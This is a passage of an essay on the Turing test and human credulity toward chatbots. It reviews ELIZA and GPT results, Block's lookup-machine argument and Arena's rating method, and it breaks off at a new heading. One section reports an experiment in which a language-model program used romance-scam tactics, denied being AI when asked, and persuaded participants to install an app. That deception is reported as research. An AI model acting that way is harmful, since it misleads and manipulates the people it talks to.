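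| Tweets | Rated by Democrats | Rated by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 3.39 | 3.70 |
| Conservative | 4.17 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the other side's tweets about 0.3 points more bot-like than participants on that side did. This bias was just as large for tweets by ordinary users as for the Russian ones. We would expect this if people held opponents to a stricter standard of evidence, which catches more bots but also wrongly accuses more people. If emotion had simply distracted the participants, they should have become worse at telling the two kinds of tweet apart.

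The effect is modest. The participants gave the Russian tweets an average of 4.26 and the others 3.29, so whether a tweet was actually Russian moved their ratings about three times as much as their politics did. They also knew that some accounts might be bots, and they never talked to any of them. *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025), a more recent experiment with 619 people, found that partisanship explained systematic mistakes in telling bots from humans, even though participants said they wanted to avoid bots. Motive evidently affects these judgments, but it can make people more suspicious as well as more trusting.

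### A week of affectionate messages

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to Epstein's situation. They told 22 participants, mostly from a university, that they would exchange messages with two people for a week. One of the two was actually a program built on language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It added typing mistakes, waited before answering and started conversations itself. Both the human and the program used tactics taken from romance scams.

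The participants trusted the program more than the human and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. On the last day each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent did so when the program asked, compared with 18 per cent when the human did. When the program forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, it blamed its own forgetfulness, and participants accepted this. One participant asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer her, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

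These people may not have wanted to believe. When the researchers revealed that one partner was a program, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel, after learning an answer, that it had been obvious. That can explain why people reinterpreted odd moments, but not why nearly all of them chose the right partner. If they had been guessing, about 11 would have been right, and the chance of 20 or more is roughly 6 in 100,000. They must have noticed real differences during the week without concluding that one partner was a program.

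Participants' fondness for the program did not stop them from identifying it either. One couldn't believe that a "new friend wasn't real", so at least one person had something to lose. This suggests that they had missed the program earlier more because the possibility had not occurred to them than because they were unwilling to accept it. The evidence is not decisive, because the announcement forced them to suspect one of two partners, and they had much less at stake after a week of study messages than someone hoping for marriage. The program was also far more capable than Julia or Ivana, so it relied less on people wanting to believe in it.

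### How to separate the three causes

Expectation, persona and desire can all lead a judge to say "human", but they should do so under different conditions. The strange remark from the earlier examples shows how. Every program makes it, and so does one ordinary person in 100, or one in two of the people whom the persona imitates. After a single such remark, a judge who follows Bayes's rule should put these chances on the other party being human:

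| What the judge knows | Program poses as an ordinary adult | Program has a persona that excuses the remark |
|---|---|---|
| No warning (1 correspondent in 1,000 is a program) | 91% | 99.8% |
| Warning (half the correspondents are programs) | 1% | 33% |

A persona adds 9 percentage points without a warning and 32 with one, so it helps a program most when judges are looking for machines. Desire should matter most when the evidence is close to the judge's standard. Suppose a judge normally says "human" when the chance that she is talking to a person is above 50 per cent, but lowers that standard to 30 per cent when she hopes for a person. Her hope changes the verdict only in the bottom right-hand corner, where the chance is between those two figures. Judges without a warning already think they are talking to a human, so desire isn't needed to explain their mistake after one remark. There is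 more for desire to explain when people keep believing through days or months of strange replies, as Barry and Epstein did.

An experiment could test this by varying all three causes at once. Each participant would chat for half an hour with either a simple bot or a person. Half the participants would be told beforehand that their partner might be a program. Half the bots would use a persona, such as a foreigner with poor English, and half the human partners would fit the same description. To give half the participants a reason to want a human partner, the researchers would let them choose their partner from a set of profiles and expect to meet that person afterwards. The rest would get a partner at random and expect no meeting. Offering money if the partner turned out to be human would be simpler, but it would reveal to the unwarned participants that their partner might be a program. After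 the chat, the researchers would ask what the partner was like, and only then whether it was a program.

| Possible cause | Effect on verdicts about the bot | Effect on verdicts about real people |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Without a warning, far more judges call it human | Without a warning, somewhat more judges call them human |
| Persona | More judges call it human, especially after a warning | Judges find it harder to tell them from the bot |
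| Desire lowers the standard | Hopeful judges call it human more often | Hopeful judges call them human more often |
| Desire prevents questions | Hopeful judges call it human more often, but not when they read other judges' conversations | Little change |
| Emotion takes up attention | Emotional judges call it human more often | Emotional judges call them human less often |

The experiment would have to be much larger than most of those described so far. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 33 to 43 per cent in how often judges call the bot human, researchers would need about 370 conversations with a stake and 370 without. A strong stake is also hard to create ethically, because some participants would be hoping to meet a person who doesn't exist. Gressel and colleagues limited their study to seven days partly for such reasons.

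None of the experiments described here varies all three causes. Corti and Gillespie told people different things in different experiments, and Jones and Bergen compared a language model with and without a persona. Neither study gave judges a stake in the answer. Schweitzer and colleagues compared people with opposite stakes, but told all of them about bots. Gressel and colleagues came closest to a real courtship, but warned nobody until the end and did not vary how much the participants had to lose.

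## What does a 1960s program score when judges know to look for a machine?

Jones and Bergen told every judge that a witness might be a machine. In three studies published between 2023 and 2026, they tested language models from OpenAI and Meta, and each study also included a modern copy of ELIZA that follows the DOCTOR script.

Jones and Bergen (2023) included ELIZA in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* partly to measure the ELIZA effect and partly to check the judges. They point out that judges who were guessing would call even a silent witness human 50 per cent of the time. If the same judges usually recognise ELIZA as a machine, they can't all be guessing.

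### A game open to anyone

Jones and Bergen ran the first study on a website where anyone could play a two-party test. They advertised it on social media, and 1,979 people played 6,845 games of up to five minutes each. Apart from ELIZA, the machine witnesses were 45 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. These versions differed mainly in their prompts, the written instructions for how the model should behave.

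At quiet times there was often nobody else online, so some judges met one machine after another and came to expect a machine. Jones and Bergen therefore excluded 2,104 games in which the judge's last three witnesses had all been machines. Even in the 4,730 games they analysed, only 17 per cent of the witnesses were people.

Judges called ELIZA human in 22 per cent of its games. Every version of GPT-3.5 scored lower, GPT-4 scored from 6 to 50 per cent depending on the prompt, and real people scored 66 per cent.

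ELIZA's lead over GPT-3.5 could easily be chance. ELIZA got 22 per cent in 171 games, and the best GPT-3.5 version got 20 per cent in 79. The website also gave more games to versions that were doing well, so the weak ones played few, and one GPT-4 version's 6 per cent is a single success in 18. But the prompt clearly mattered a great deal. GPT-4 got 50 per cent in 855 games with the best prompt and 31 per cent in 446 with another.

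All the GPT-4 versions ran on the same model, so a score of 6 or 31 per cent is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do. The best prompt told it to play a sassy young person who typed in lower case, spelled badly, knew little and was bad at maths. Eugene Goostman's persona gave judges a reason to excuse what the program could not do, whereas this one mostly hid what GPT-4 could do, because a witness with perfect spelling and wide knowledge looks like a machine. ELIZA has no such abilities to hide, and Jones and Bergen accept that its score somewhat supports the view that the Turing test is not a sensitive test of intelligence.

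### One game each for paid judges

For their next study, Jones and Bergen preregistered their predictions, recording them before they collected the data. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 100 were human witnesses, and each of the others judged a single game against ELIZA, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or a person.

Jones and Bergen found that GPT-3.5 passed in 50 per cent of games, almost as often as GPT-4 (54 per cent). ELIZA again passed in 22 per cent. With about 100 games per witness, ELIZA's true rate was probably between 15 and 31 per cent. That is well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the judges could tell ELIZA from a person better than chance.

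The two studies differed more than ELIZA's identical scores suggest. GPT-3.5 scored only 14 per cent in 28 games on the website, but 50 per cent in the later study with a lightly edited version of the same prompt. Practice alone doesn't explain the website players' judgements, since the figure for their first games was about the same (16 per cent). But they had chosen to play a game about spotting AI, and they leaned towards answering "machine", perhaps because they assumed that few people were online. The same sort of witness can get very different scores from different judges, so ELIZA's 22 per cent is mainly useful for comparison with other witnesses in the same test.

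The published version of this study (2025) adds a replication with undergraduates. Jones and Bergen gave the same prompt to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and the students judged it human 77 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for real people.

### Choosing ELIZA over a person

A judge in a two-party test can call ELIZA human without comparing it with anyone, but the third study used a three-party test, so judges always had a person to compare it with. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers, each played four games as judge and four as human witness. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games and released the results as a preprint in March 2025 and in PNAS in May 2026.

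Jones and Bergen report that judges picked ELIZA over the real person in 31 of 133 games, or 23 per cent. Prolific workers picked it in 27 per cent of games and undergraduates in 18 per cent. The students did better than the workers against every machine in the test, possibly because they could ask a fellow student about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus.

With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o won 21 per cent of its games and GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent. Jones and Bergen analysed the two groups of judges separately, and neither model did significantly better than ELIZA with either group. For GPT-4.5 this may be only because the groups were small. It won 50 of 141 games across both groups, and chance alone would produce a gap that large between it and ELIZA only about 3 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, but it scored 77 per cent with the undergraduates, when it had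 a persona and the judges had nobody to compare it with.

The introverted, slangy persona that raised GPT-4.5's win rate to 73 per cent also raised that of Meta's LLaMa from 38 to 56. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven language models. Nobody tuned ELIZA for the game, and it played a therapist against students and paid volunteers.

Five minutes may be too short to find a good imitator's weaknesses, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific workers and a 15-minute limit. They also did not let judges end a game early. A typical conversation now had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5, which won 59 per cent of its games. LLaMa won 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

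| Witness | Public two-party test | Paid two-party test | Three-party test, 5 minutes | Three-party test, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5–20% | 50% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 6–50% | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | – | – | 21% | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | – | – | 36% | – |
| GPT-4.5, persona | – | – | 73% | – |
| LLaMa, minimal prompt | – | – | 38% | – |
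| LLaMa, persona | – | – | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| People | 66% | 67% | – | – |

The two-party figures are pass rates and the three-party figures are win rates, so ELIZA's 22 and 23 per cent don't measure quite the same thing.

Comparing only Prolific workers best shows the effect of the extra time. Among them, ELIZA's score fell from 27 to 17 per cent and LLaMa's from 65 to 56. Each drop could be chance, with odds of about one in ten, but both scores fell. ELIZA's drop also fits the idea that, among the five-minute games, it did better in the longer ones only because judges who recognised it had stopped early.

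### "I don't think AI would be so rude"

About one judge in five mistook the program for a person. The judges' explanations suggest that many of them thought about the problem but expected a different kind of machine, so gullibility alone probably doesn't explain the result.

In the public test, some judges said that ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model. In the three-party test, one judge picked it as the human because "they were sarcastic", and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Bobrow's vice president had also thought DOCTOR's replies were rude. The recent judges had a further reason to think ELIZA was human, because the chatbots they knew were polite, wordy and eager to help, and ELIZA is none of these. Jones and Bergen add that ELIZA asserts so little that it almost never gets a fact wrong.

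The judges had to choose between a person and an AI, and by 2023 most people probably understood "an AI" to mean something like ChatGPT. ELIZA is neither a person nor that kind of AI. A short, evasive answer is unlikely from a modern assistant and fairly likely from a bored stranger paid to chat, so by Bayes's rule it is evidence for a person. The judges were wrong about which machines might be in the test, but they did not trust the witness more than they should have. They would probably have done better if they had been told that one of the machines was a therapist program from 1966. If this explanation is right, ELIZA could become more convincing as people get used to better chatbots.

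It isn't clear how many of the mistakes this explains. Jones and Bergen say that many participants chose ELIZA because it did not meet their expectations of an AI, but they don't give a share and allow that some judges may have been gullible or inattentive. If every mistake in the paid two-party test came from a judge guessing at random, 44 per cent of the judges who met ELIZA must have been guessing. The true share is probably much lower, because some judges gave reasons specific to ELIZA. But people give their reasons after deciding, and in the three-party test some could say only that they "can just tell".

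Most judges recognised ELIZA as a machine. Those in the paid two-party test usually had good reasons, such as its unnatural replies and its failure to follow the conversation. When judges rejected GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, they complained instead that it was forcing a persona, was too informal or had no personality.

In the three-party test, judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often the witness's style of writing (27 per cent) or how the conversation flowed (23 per cent). When they mentioned knowledge, they often took ignorance as a sign that the witness was human. One judge chose a witness "because they made an error". Turing had expected wrong sums to help a machine in much the same way. Verdicts based on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, because language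 models tend to show more knowledge than a person would. But ELIZA has no knowledge to show, so judges who take ignorance as evidence of a human will sometimes pick it.

### Does it help to know about language models?

Knowing about language models seemed to help players in the public test. Jones and Bergen found that players who said they knew more about them were more accurate. Most of the difference was between people who said they knew nothing and everyone else.

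Jones and Bergen made this one of five preregistered predictions for the paid two-party test, and three held up. Judges could identify ELIZA but could not reliably identify GPT-4. They called people human more often than they did GPT-4, and they called GPT-4 human more often than they did ELIZA. But GPT-4 did not do significantly better than GPT-3.5, and judges who rated their own knowledge of language models highly were no more accurate than the rest. Knowledge also had no consistent effect in the three-party test and no effect in the 15-minute replication.

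The original finding may have been a fluke. Jones and Bergen tested five characteristics of the players, including age and education, and only knowledge seemed to matter. If none of the five had any real effect, a result that strong would still turn up for at least one about 6 per cent of the time. The later studies were also too small to rule out a slight benefit, and they may have had fewer complete beginners, since most of the paid judges knew something about language models by 2024.

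These judges all rated their own knowledge, and someone who understands how a model learns to predict words may not know what to ask it. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, or letting judges practise with feedback. Players of the public game did become more accurate as they played more. Knowing about language models might make judges worse at identifying ELIZA, because a judge who knows how ChatGPT writes may notice that ELIZA writes differently and conclude that it's human. The published figures combine the results for all the witnesses, so they neither support nor rule out this possibility.

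### Is ELIZA too easy to spot?

ELIZA, which Weizenbaum described in 1966, is a weak baseline, and Jones and Bergen concede that a critic could always ask for a harder one. Judges who identify ELIZA as a machine have shown that they are paying attention, but they may still be bad at identifying other programs.

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave 109 students transcripts from the public test and asked whether each witness was a person or a machine. The students correctly identified ELIZA 85 per cent of the time but the best version of GPT-4 only 22 per cent of the time. They called that version human more often (78 per cent) than they did real people (58 per cent). When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the same transcripts, both models identified ELIZA every time, but their verdicts overall were right only 31 and 36 per cent of the time. Since both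 models did worse than chance overall, identifying ELIZA evidently takes very little skill.

Harder opponents than ELIZA existed long before language models became good at conversation. In 2012, more than 100 people chatted online with ELIZA and five later chatbots for the study *Can Machines Talk?* (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2016). They scored each program's conversation from 0 (poor and machinelike) to 100 (humanlike), with 50 meaning good but still machinelike.

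| Program | Average score |
|---|---|
| ELIZA | 25 |
| Ultra Hal | 40 |
| JFred | 46 |
| Elbot | 49 |
| Cleverbot | 62 |
| Eugene Goostman | 64 |

ELIZA's 25 is a score on a scale that mixes how well a program talks with how human it seems, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the judges took ELIZA for a person. There were no human witnesses, and the researchers told the judges that ELIZA was a program because they had no time to disguise its website. Telling them may have lowered its score. Judges also used the scale very differently. One gave ELIZA 100 because it had expressed emotions appropriately, but gave Elbot and Ultra Hal 10 each. Another suspected that one of the other five programs was a person acting like a bot. Still, the gap of almost 40 points between ELIZA and Eugene Goostman is too large for a few unusual judges to explain.

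Shah and colleagues also found that some groups of judges were more generous than others. Judges whose first language was not English gave Eugene Goostman an average score of 69, while native speakers gave it 53. For ELIZA the averages were 26 and 22, so a researcher who compared the two groups using only ELIZA would have concluded that they judged much alike.

Jones and Bergen also respond to the charge that the language models they tested passed by superficial tricks, such as using grammar and vocabulary that judges don't expect from an AI. They argue that a machine might fail a three-party test for superficial reasons but cannot pass on tricks alone, because it has to beat a real person every time it wins. The preprint of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) says the machine must appear more human than each person it is compared with. The journal version says more human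 than half of them, which is the right standard for a win rate of 50 per cent.

The reply rules out judges who find every witness convincing as the explanation for GPT-4.5's 73 per cent, since they would give any machine about 50. But a single win over a real person proves very little, since ELIZA had 31 of them. The format also doesn't protect against judges who share a mistaken idea of how people write. If most of them think that slang and shyness are signs of a person, a machine that uses slang and acts shy will beat an ordinary person who writes in full sentences, perhaps well over half the time.

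Jones and Bergen come close to saying this. They describe the test as measuring how well a witness fits the judge's picture of people, and they suggest that the human witnesses might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Both that and giving a simple bot the same persona would be worth trying. Because none of the three studies did so, the comparison with ELIZA can't show how much of the 73 per cent came from the persona alone. A simple bot with that persona might well do better than ELIZA in a five-minute game. It would have much more trouble over 15 minutes, because shyness can excuse short answers but not repeated ones.

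## Do these cases refute behavioural tests?

ELIZA beat a real person in 31 of 133 games, against judges who knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine. MGonz and Julia passed with people who expected no machine at all. A behavioural test judges a system by what it does, without looking at how it works, and these cases suggest a short argument against all such tests:

1. Simple bots have passed as human.
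2. Simple bots are not intelligent.
3. Therefore, passing as human does not show that a machine is intelligent.

Humphrys used to regard his title "How my program passed the Turing Test" as a bit of a joke, but by 2008 he thought one could make a case for taking it literally. In his view, ELIZA, MGonz, AOLiza and Jenny18 had all passed by trickery, and the right response was "so what".

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise for programs like these. The first premise is the problem, because "passed as human" covers both a man in Iowa who took MGonz for a rude student and a judge who questioned two witnesses and picked the wrong one. To support a conclusion about Turing's test, the first premise must also be about that test.

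### Was it a real test?

In *Can Machines Think?* (2004, first published in 1985), the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that people typically misjudge the test by orders of magnitude. He thought the judge's freedom to ask anything made it so demanding that no computer was likely ever to pass. In a passage that Shieber quotes, Dennett calls tacit restrictions on the judges' questions a common "misapplication" of the test, which often leads people to overestimate drastically what existing computers can do. Firschein's *Turing Tests* (1986), a newsgroup post, reports Dennett's conclusions that the unrestricted test is strong enough if people use it well, but that "cheapened versions" are everywhere.

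An unsuspecting chat partner restricts a test more than any rule does, because he has no reason to ask testing questions. Barry asked Julia whether it was real, and the stranger in Iowa told MGonz that it sounded like a robot, but both men accepted replies that a judge should reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* likewise says that fooling ordinary observers in other circumstances is not enough. Over many trials, the program has to often fool a questioner who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine, so MGonz's conversation does not count as a test by that standard.

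Humphrys writes that whenever a program passes, critics say that it "wasn't a real Turing Test". His complaint is fair, because someone who can disqualify a test after seeing the result can defend the Turing Test against any evidence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) describes a similar habit called the AI effect, in which people assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine does it, and then decide that it never did.

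One way to judge whether an exclusion is fair is to check whether its condition was on record before the machine passed. Turing published his game 39 years before MGonz went online, and it already required the interrogator to work out which witness was which. MGonz's human partner had no such task, so it is fair to exclude that case. It would be harder to justify excluding GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate on the grounds that it used a shy, slangy persona, since Turing's own game begins with a man pretending to be a woman.

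Gonçalves thinks Turing ruled out machines engineered specifically to pass. Turing wanted human-like mistakes to come from learning, not special coaching, and in a 1951 lecture he said that arranging a machine's education to produce an intended structure would be "a gross form of cheating". But he also expected a machine programmed for the game to get sums wrong on purpose, which looks a lot like coaching. A judge cannot tell from a conversation how the builders prepared a machine, so someone would have to look into its history to enforce a ban on specially engineered machines, and the test would no longer be purely behavioural.

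The argument from fooled users is stronger when the judges have been warned that they may be talking to a program. The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, uses the 1991 Loebner contest, where five of ten judges took Weintraub's program for a person. The rules forbade trick questions, but Block, who was one of the referees, admits that he failed to enforce them. He says this made little difference because most of the judges didn't know how to ask a trick question. He concludes that the program did well in a test that was in effect unrestricted. That conclusion is generous, given only ten judges with about seven minutes each, but the contest does show that judges' inexperience can have the same effect as a rule against trick questions.

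ELIZA's 31 wins are harder to dismiss, because those judges had been warned, could compare it with a human witness and could ask anything they liked. But ELIZA also lost 102 games. Even a machine that typed at random would have some tiny chance of fooling a judge once, and Shieber (2007) says in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that, to his knowledge, nobody has ever held that a single win is enough to pass.

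### Block's machine, which needs no gullible judge

Block's best-known argument, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), predates the contest. The paper begins with a complaint about judges. ELIZA is "totally without intelligence" but good at fooling people in short conversations, so a more complex but equally mindless program might fool almost anyone. Judges can also err in the other direction and reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. Block thought it silly for the nature of intelligence to depend on how suspicious people are or how much they know about computers.

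Choosing better judges doesn't solve this. One could require them to be good at thinking about thinking, but Block points out that the test would then use thought to define thought. Even the best thinkers would sometimes be wrong.

Block therefore removed the judge from the definition. If we can specify what makes a reply sensible without mentioning intelligence, he says, then intelligence in conversation would be the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. The system must also be able to answer questions nobody asked, so it no longer matters whether anyone thinks of a clever one. Block chose the word "capacity" so that the definition would include people who are paralysed or who decide to play dumb.

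The simple bots all fail this version. For example, when ELIZA asks whether thinking of "nothing about it" brings anything else to mind, the question is not sensible, even if the user likes it. The fooled users are a reason to improve the definition, but Block went on to describe a machine that meets the improved definition and still has no intelligence.

1. Its programmers list every opening remark that a person could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, since a keyboard has a limited number of keys and people type at a limited speed.
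2. For each remark they store one sensible reply, perhaps the one that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, again with one stored reply for each, and continue until the hour is used up.
4. During the test, the machine finds the judge's latest remark in this tree and prints the reply stored under it.

The machine gives a sensible reply to anything a judge can type in an hour, but it only looks things up. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays.

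The lookup machine's replies really are sensible, and even the most careful judge would have to say so. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. His argument for this would be just as good if no simple bot had ever fooled anybody. The stories of the vice president, Barry and Epstein support his complaint about judges, but they have no bearing on the lookup machine.

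### Running out of memory

One objection is that no one could build Block's machine. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's test needs about 100 sentences. That makes (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations, which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity for sensible replies. If that definition were right, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Block argues that his machine is too big to build but involves no contradiction, so the definition is wrong.

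Shieber agrees that Block's machine is conceivable, so passing the test cannot logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks passing can give us almost as good a guarantee if we accept a statistical proof and assume that the machine must be physically possible. He borrows from computer science the interactive proof, in which one party convinces another by answering questions it could not predict. If a machine keeps giving sensible answers to unpredictable questions, and no physical memory could hold all the answers it would have needed, it must be doing something other than looking them up. He claims only to defeat Block's argument, and leaves open whether another argument against the test succeeds.

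On Block's figures, the tree quickly becomes too large to store. It must contain a separate reply for every series of remarks the judge might make, and after six sentences there are 10<sup>90</sup> possible series, compared with roughly 10<sup>80</sup> particles in the observable universe.

But that assumes a judge who might say anything. If she picks each remark from about 20 common pleasantries, five turns allow only 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, different sequences, and a phone could store a reply for each. Real judges are somewhere in between, and Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in most games. Block also saw this possibility, suggesting that a machine which only had to do as well as most people might combine a fairly small tree with a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. Shieber's proof therefore works only with judges who ask things the programmers could not have expected, which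 few of the people in these cases did.

### Stricter tests and longer ones

Shieber had been much harsher about the Loebner Prize. In 1994 he concluded that it had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful result and that the technology was not ready for such a contest. He imagined an annual prize, founded in 1492, for the highest flight under human power. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first year. Nobody can invent the wing in the year before the next contest, so everyone builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later the head of the committee reports little progress in human flight. After the 1991 event, Epstein had said much the same about progress since ELIZA.

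This is an objection to contests among weak programs. Shieber and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad were both willing to assume for the sake of argument that Turing's unrestricted test was sound. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992), Harnad said that fooling some judges some of the time has no scientific interest. His standard is that no judge could tell the machine from a person in a lifetime. He asks us to imagine a pen pal we have written to all our lives. We would infer that the pen pal had a mind without ever seeing him, so Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to demand more of a machine that wrote equally well for equally long.

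Epstein's four months with Ivana suggest that making a test longer wouldn't help much on its own, since a less curious man might have written for years without trying a line of gibberish. Harnad's standard addresses this by requiring a machine to pass with "any judge", including one who thinks of sending gibberish. But no experiment can try every judge for a lifetime, so the standard is impossible to meet in practice. Harnad accepts this because he regards the test as a goal for research, but it means his version is no help in deciding what to make of a machine that passes a test next week.

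Humphrys rejects the comparison between a machine and a pen pal. He says he knows that other people are intelligent before they say anything, because he is related to them and they must work roughly as he does. A machine isn't related to him, so trickery is still possible. In terms of Bayes's rule, the pen pal starts with very high prior odds of having a mind, so his letters need to provide almost no evidence. It isn't arbitrary to ask for more evidence from a machine, which starts with lower odds, though Harnad could fairly reply that this evidence would still have to come from what the machine does.

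Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, defend the test more practically, by making it stricter. They tested one small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two ways. In the easy test, judges chatted with the model alone for two minutes. In the strict test, judges had five minutes with the model and a person side by side, earned a bonus for a right answer, and had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. When prompted to act human, the model fooled 23 of 41 judges (56 per cent) in the easy test but only 9 of 31 (29 per cent) in the strict one. Without that prompt, it fooled 13 of 41 in the easy test and 2 of 29 in the strict one.

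The numbers are small, and so many things changed at once that nobody can tell which of them helped. The easy test also had no human witnesses, so a judge who called everyone a machine would have scored perfectly. Adding a human witness doesn't stop a better imitator, as GPT-4.5's 73 per cent shows. Rahimov and colleagues criticise Jones and Bergen's three-party test because about a quarter of its judges failed to spot ELIZA. That criticism may be fair, but they didn't include ELIZA in their own test, so we don't know whether their judges would have done better.

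### What one pass is worth

Harnad dismisses all talk of percentages in these tests as "numerology". That seems fair if someone treats 30 or 50 per cent as the point at which a machine begins to think. But we can use two percentages together to judge how far a pass should shift our opinion about which kind of system produced it. The measure is again the likelihood ratio, here the chance that a capable system passes divided by the chance that a simple bot does.

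Suppose somebody releases a program on a friendly forum without announcing it, and one user chats with it and notices nothing. Suppose also that a capable system would go unnoticed in 95 per cent of such chats and a simple bot in 90 per cent, because the chats are short and nobody is looking for a machine. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06. If we first thought the program was equally likely to be either, we should now be 51 per cent sure that it is the capable one.

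This is a better reason to discount MGonz's success than saying that it wasn't a real test. Whether or not we call it a test, a pass is hardly evidence of anything if most systems would pass. We would learn more from a failure, because users notice the simple bot twice as often as the capable system (10 per cent against 5). If the user had complained about a bot, we should be only 33 per cent sure that the program was the capable one.

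The same calculation for Jones and Bergen's results gives larger ratios. The last column shows how many passes in a row, with independent judges, would move the odds from even to about 10 to 1 in favour of the capable system.

| Setting | Capable system passes | Simple bot passes | Likelihood ratio | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented forum, no warning | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 43 |
| Paid two-party test, GPT-4 and ELIZA | 54% | 22% | 2.5 | 3 |
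| Three-party test, GPT-4.5 with persona and ELIZA | 73% | 23% | 3.2 | 2 |
| Three-party test, GPT-4o without persona and ELIZA | 21% | 23% | 0.9 | No number is enough |

The forum has by far the highest pass rates, but a pass there is much weaker evidence than a pass by GPT-4 or GPT-4.5. Even GPT-4.5's ratio of 3.2 is modest, since a single win would take someone from 50 to 76 per cent sure that the winner was not ELIZA.

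The ratios are also uncertain, and they depend on which simple bot is used for comparison. ELIZA's true pass rate in the paid two-party test was probably between 15 and 31 per cent, so the ratio of 2.5 could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.6, even if GPT-4's 54 per cent were exact. If a better simple bot with a shy, slangy persona won 45 per cent of its three-party games, GPT-4.5's ratio against it would be only 1.6. A high ratio is evidence for a system like GPT-4.5 over one like ELIZA, but it doesn't settle whether either of them thinks. It doesn't rule out that the winner was a lookup machine of the kind Block describes.

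GPT-4o's result suggests that failing the test is poor evidence that a machine lacks ability. Without a persona it lost 79 per cent of its three-party games, and ELIZA lost 77 per cent, so a loss barely helps to identify which of the two was playing. Yet GPT-4o could write working programs and translate between languages, which ELIZA could not. Turing allowed for such failures, accepting that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. He claimed only that this need not trouble us if a machine played the game well.

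## Where can credulity enter evaluations of current AI models?

Credulity can raise a model's score in evaluations judged by people. Many evaluations of current models use automatic checks instead, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's impression. For example, a computer can run a program that GPT-4o has written and compare the output with the right answer.

How much credulity can affect an evaluation depends on what determines its score. The score may rest on a checkable answer or outcome, the grade of an expert who doesn't know whether a person or a machine did the work, an ordinary user's preference between two replies, or an impression, such as how well a chatbot seemed to understand.

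| What fixes the score | Examples | How credulity can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| A checked answer or outcome | Computer-checked proofs, programs that must pass tests, money donated | It can't, unless credulity is what the test measures |
| An expert's blind grade | Peer review of a paper written by an AI system | The expert trusts claims that she has no time to check |
| A lay preference | Votes for one of two anonymous replies | Voters mistake length, neat formatting or a friendly tone for quality |
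| An impression | Ratings of understanding, empathy or consciousness | There is usually nothing to check the rating against |

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known ranking by lay preference is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. According to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explicado* (2026), the site took its latest name in January 2026, and its text ranking had about 5.8 million votes on 339 models by 11 April. A user types any prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the user votes for the better reply or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the user didn't yet know the names.

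Arena ranks models using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength. Ranking them by their share of wins would be unfair because some meet weaker opponents than others. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Arena's scale follows the Elo ratings used in chess, so a model with a lead of *d* points should win with probability 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>). A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time, and 20 points only 53 per cent. Arena computes the strengths that best fit all the votes, and anyone can repeat the calculation with the code that LMArena released as *Arena-Rank*.

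Voters who don't read the replies do little harm to the ranking. If careful voters prefer the better of two models 80 per cent of the time, it leads by about 240 rating points. If half of all voters pick at random instead, its share falls to 65 per cent and its lead to about 108 points, but it still comes first. Voters who share a taste for something other than quality do more harm because they can put the worse model first, and collecting more votes then makes the wrong order look more certain without correcting it.

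### Length, formatting and good cheer

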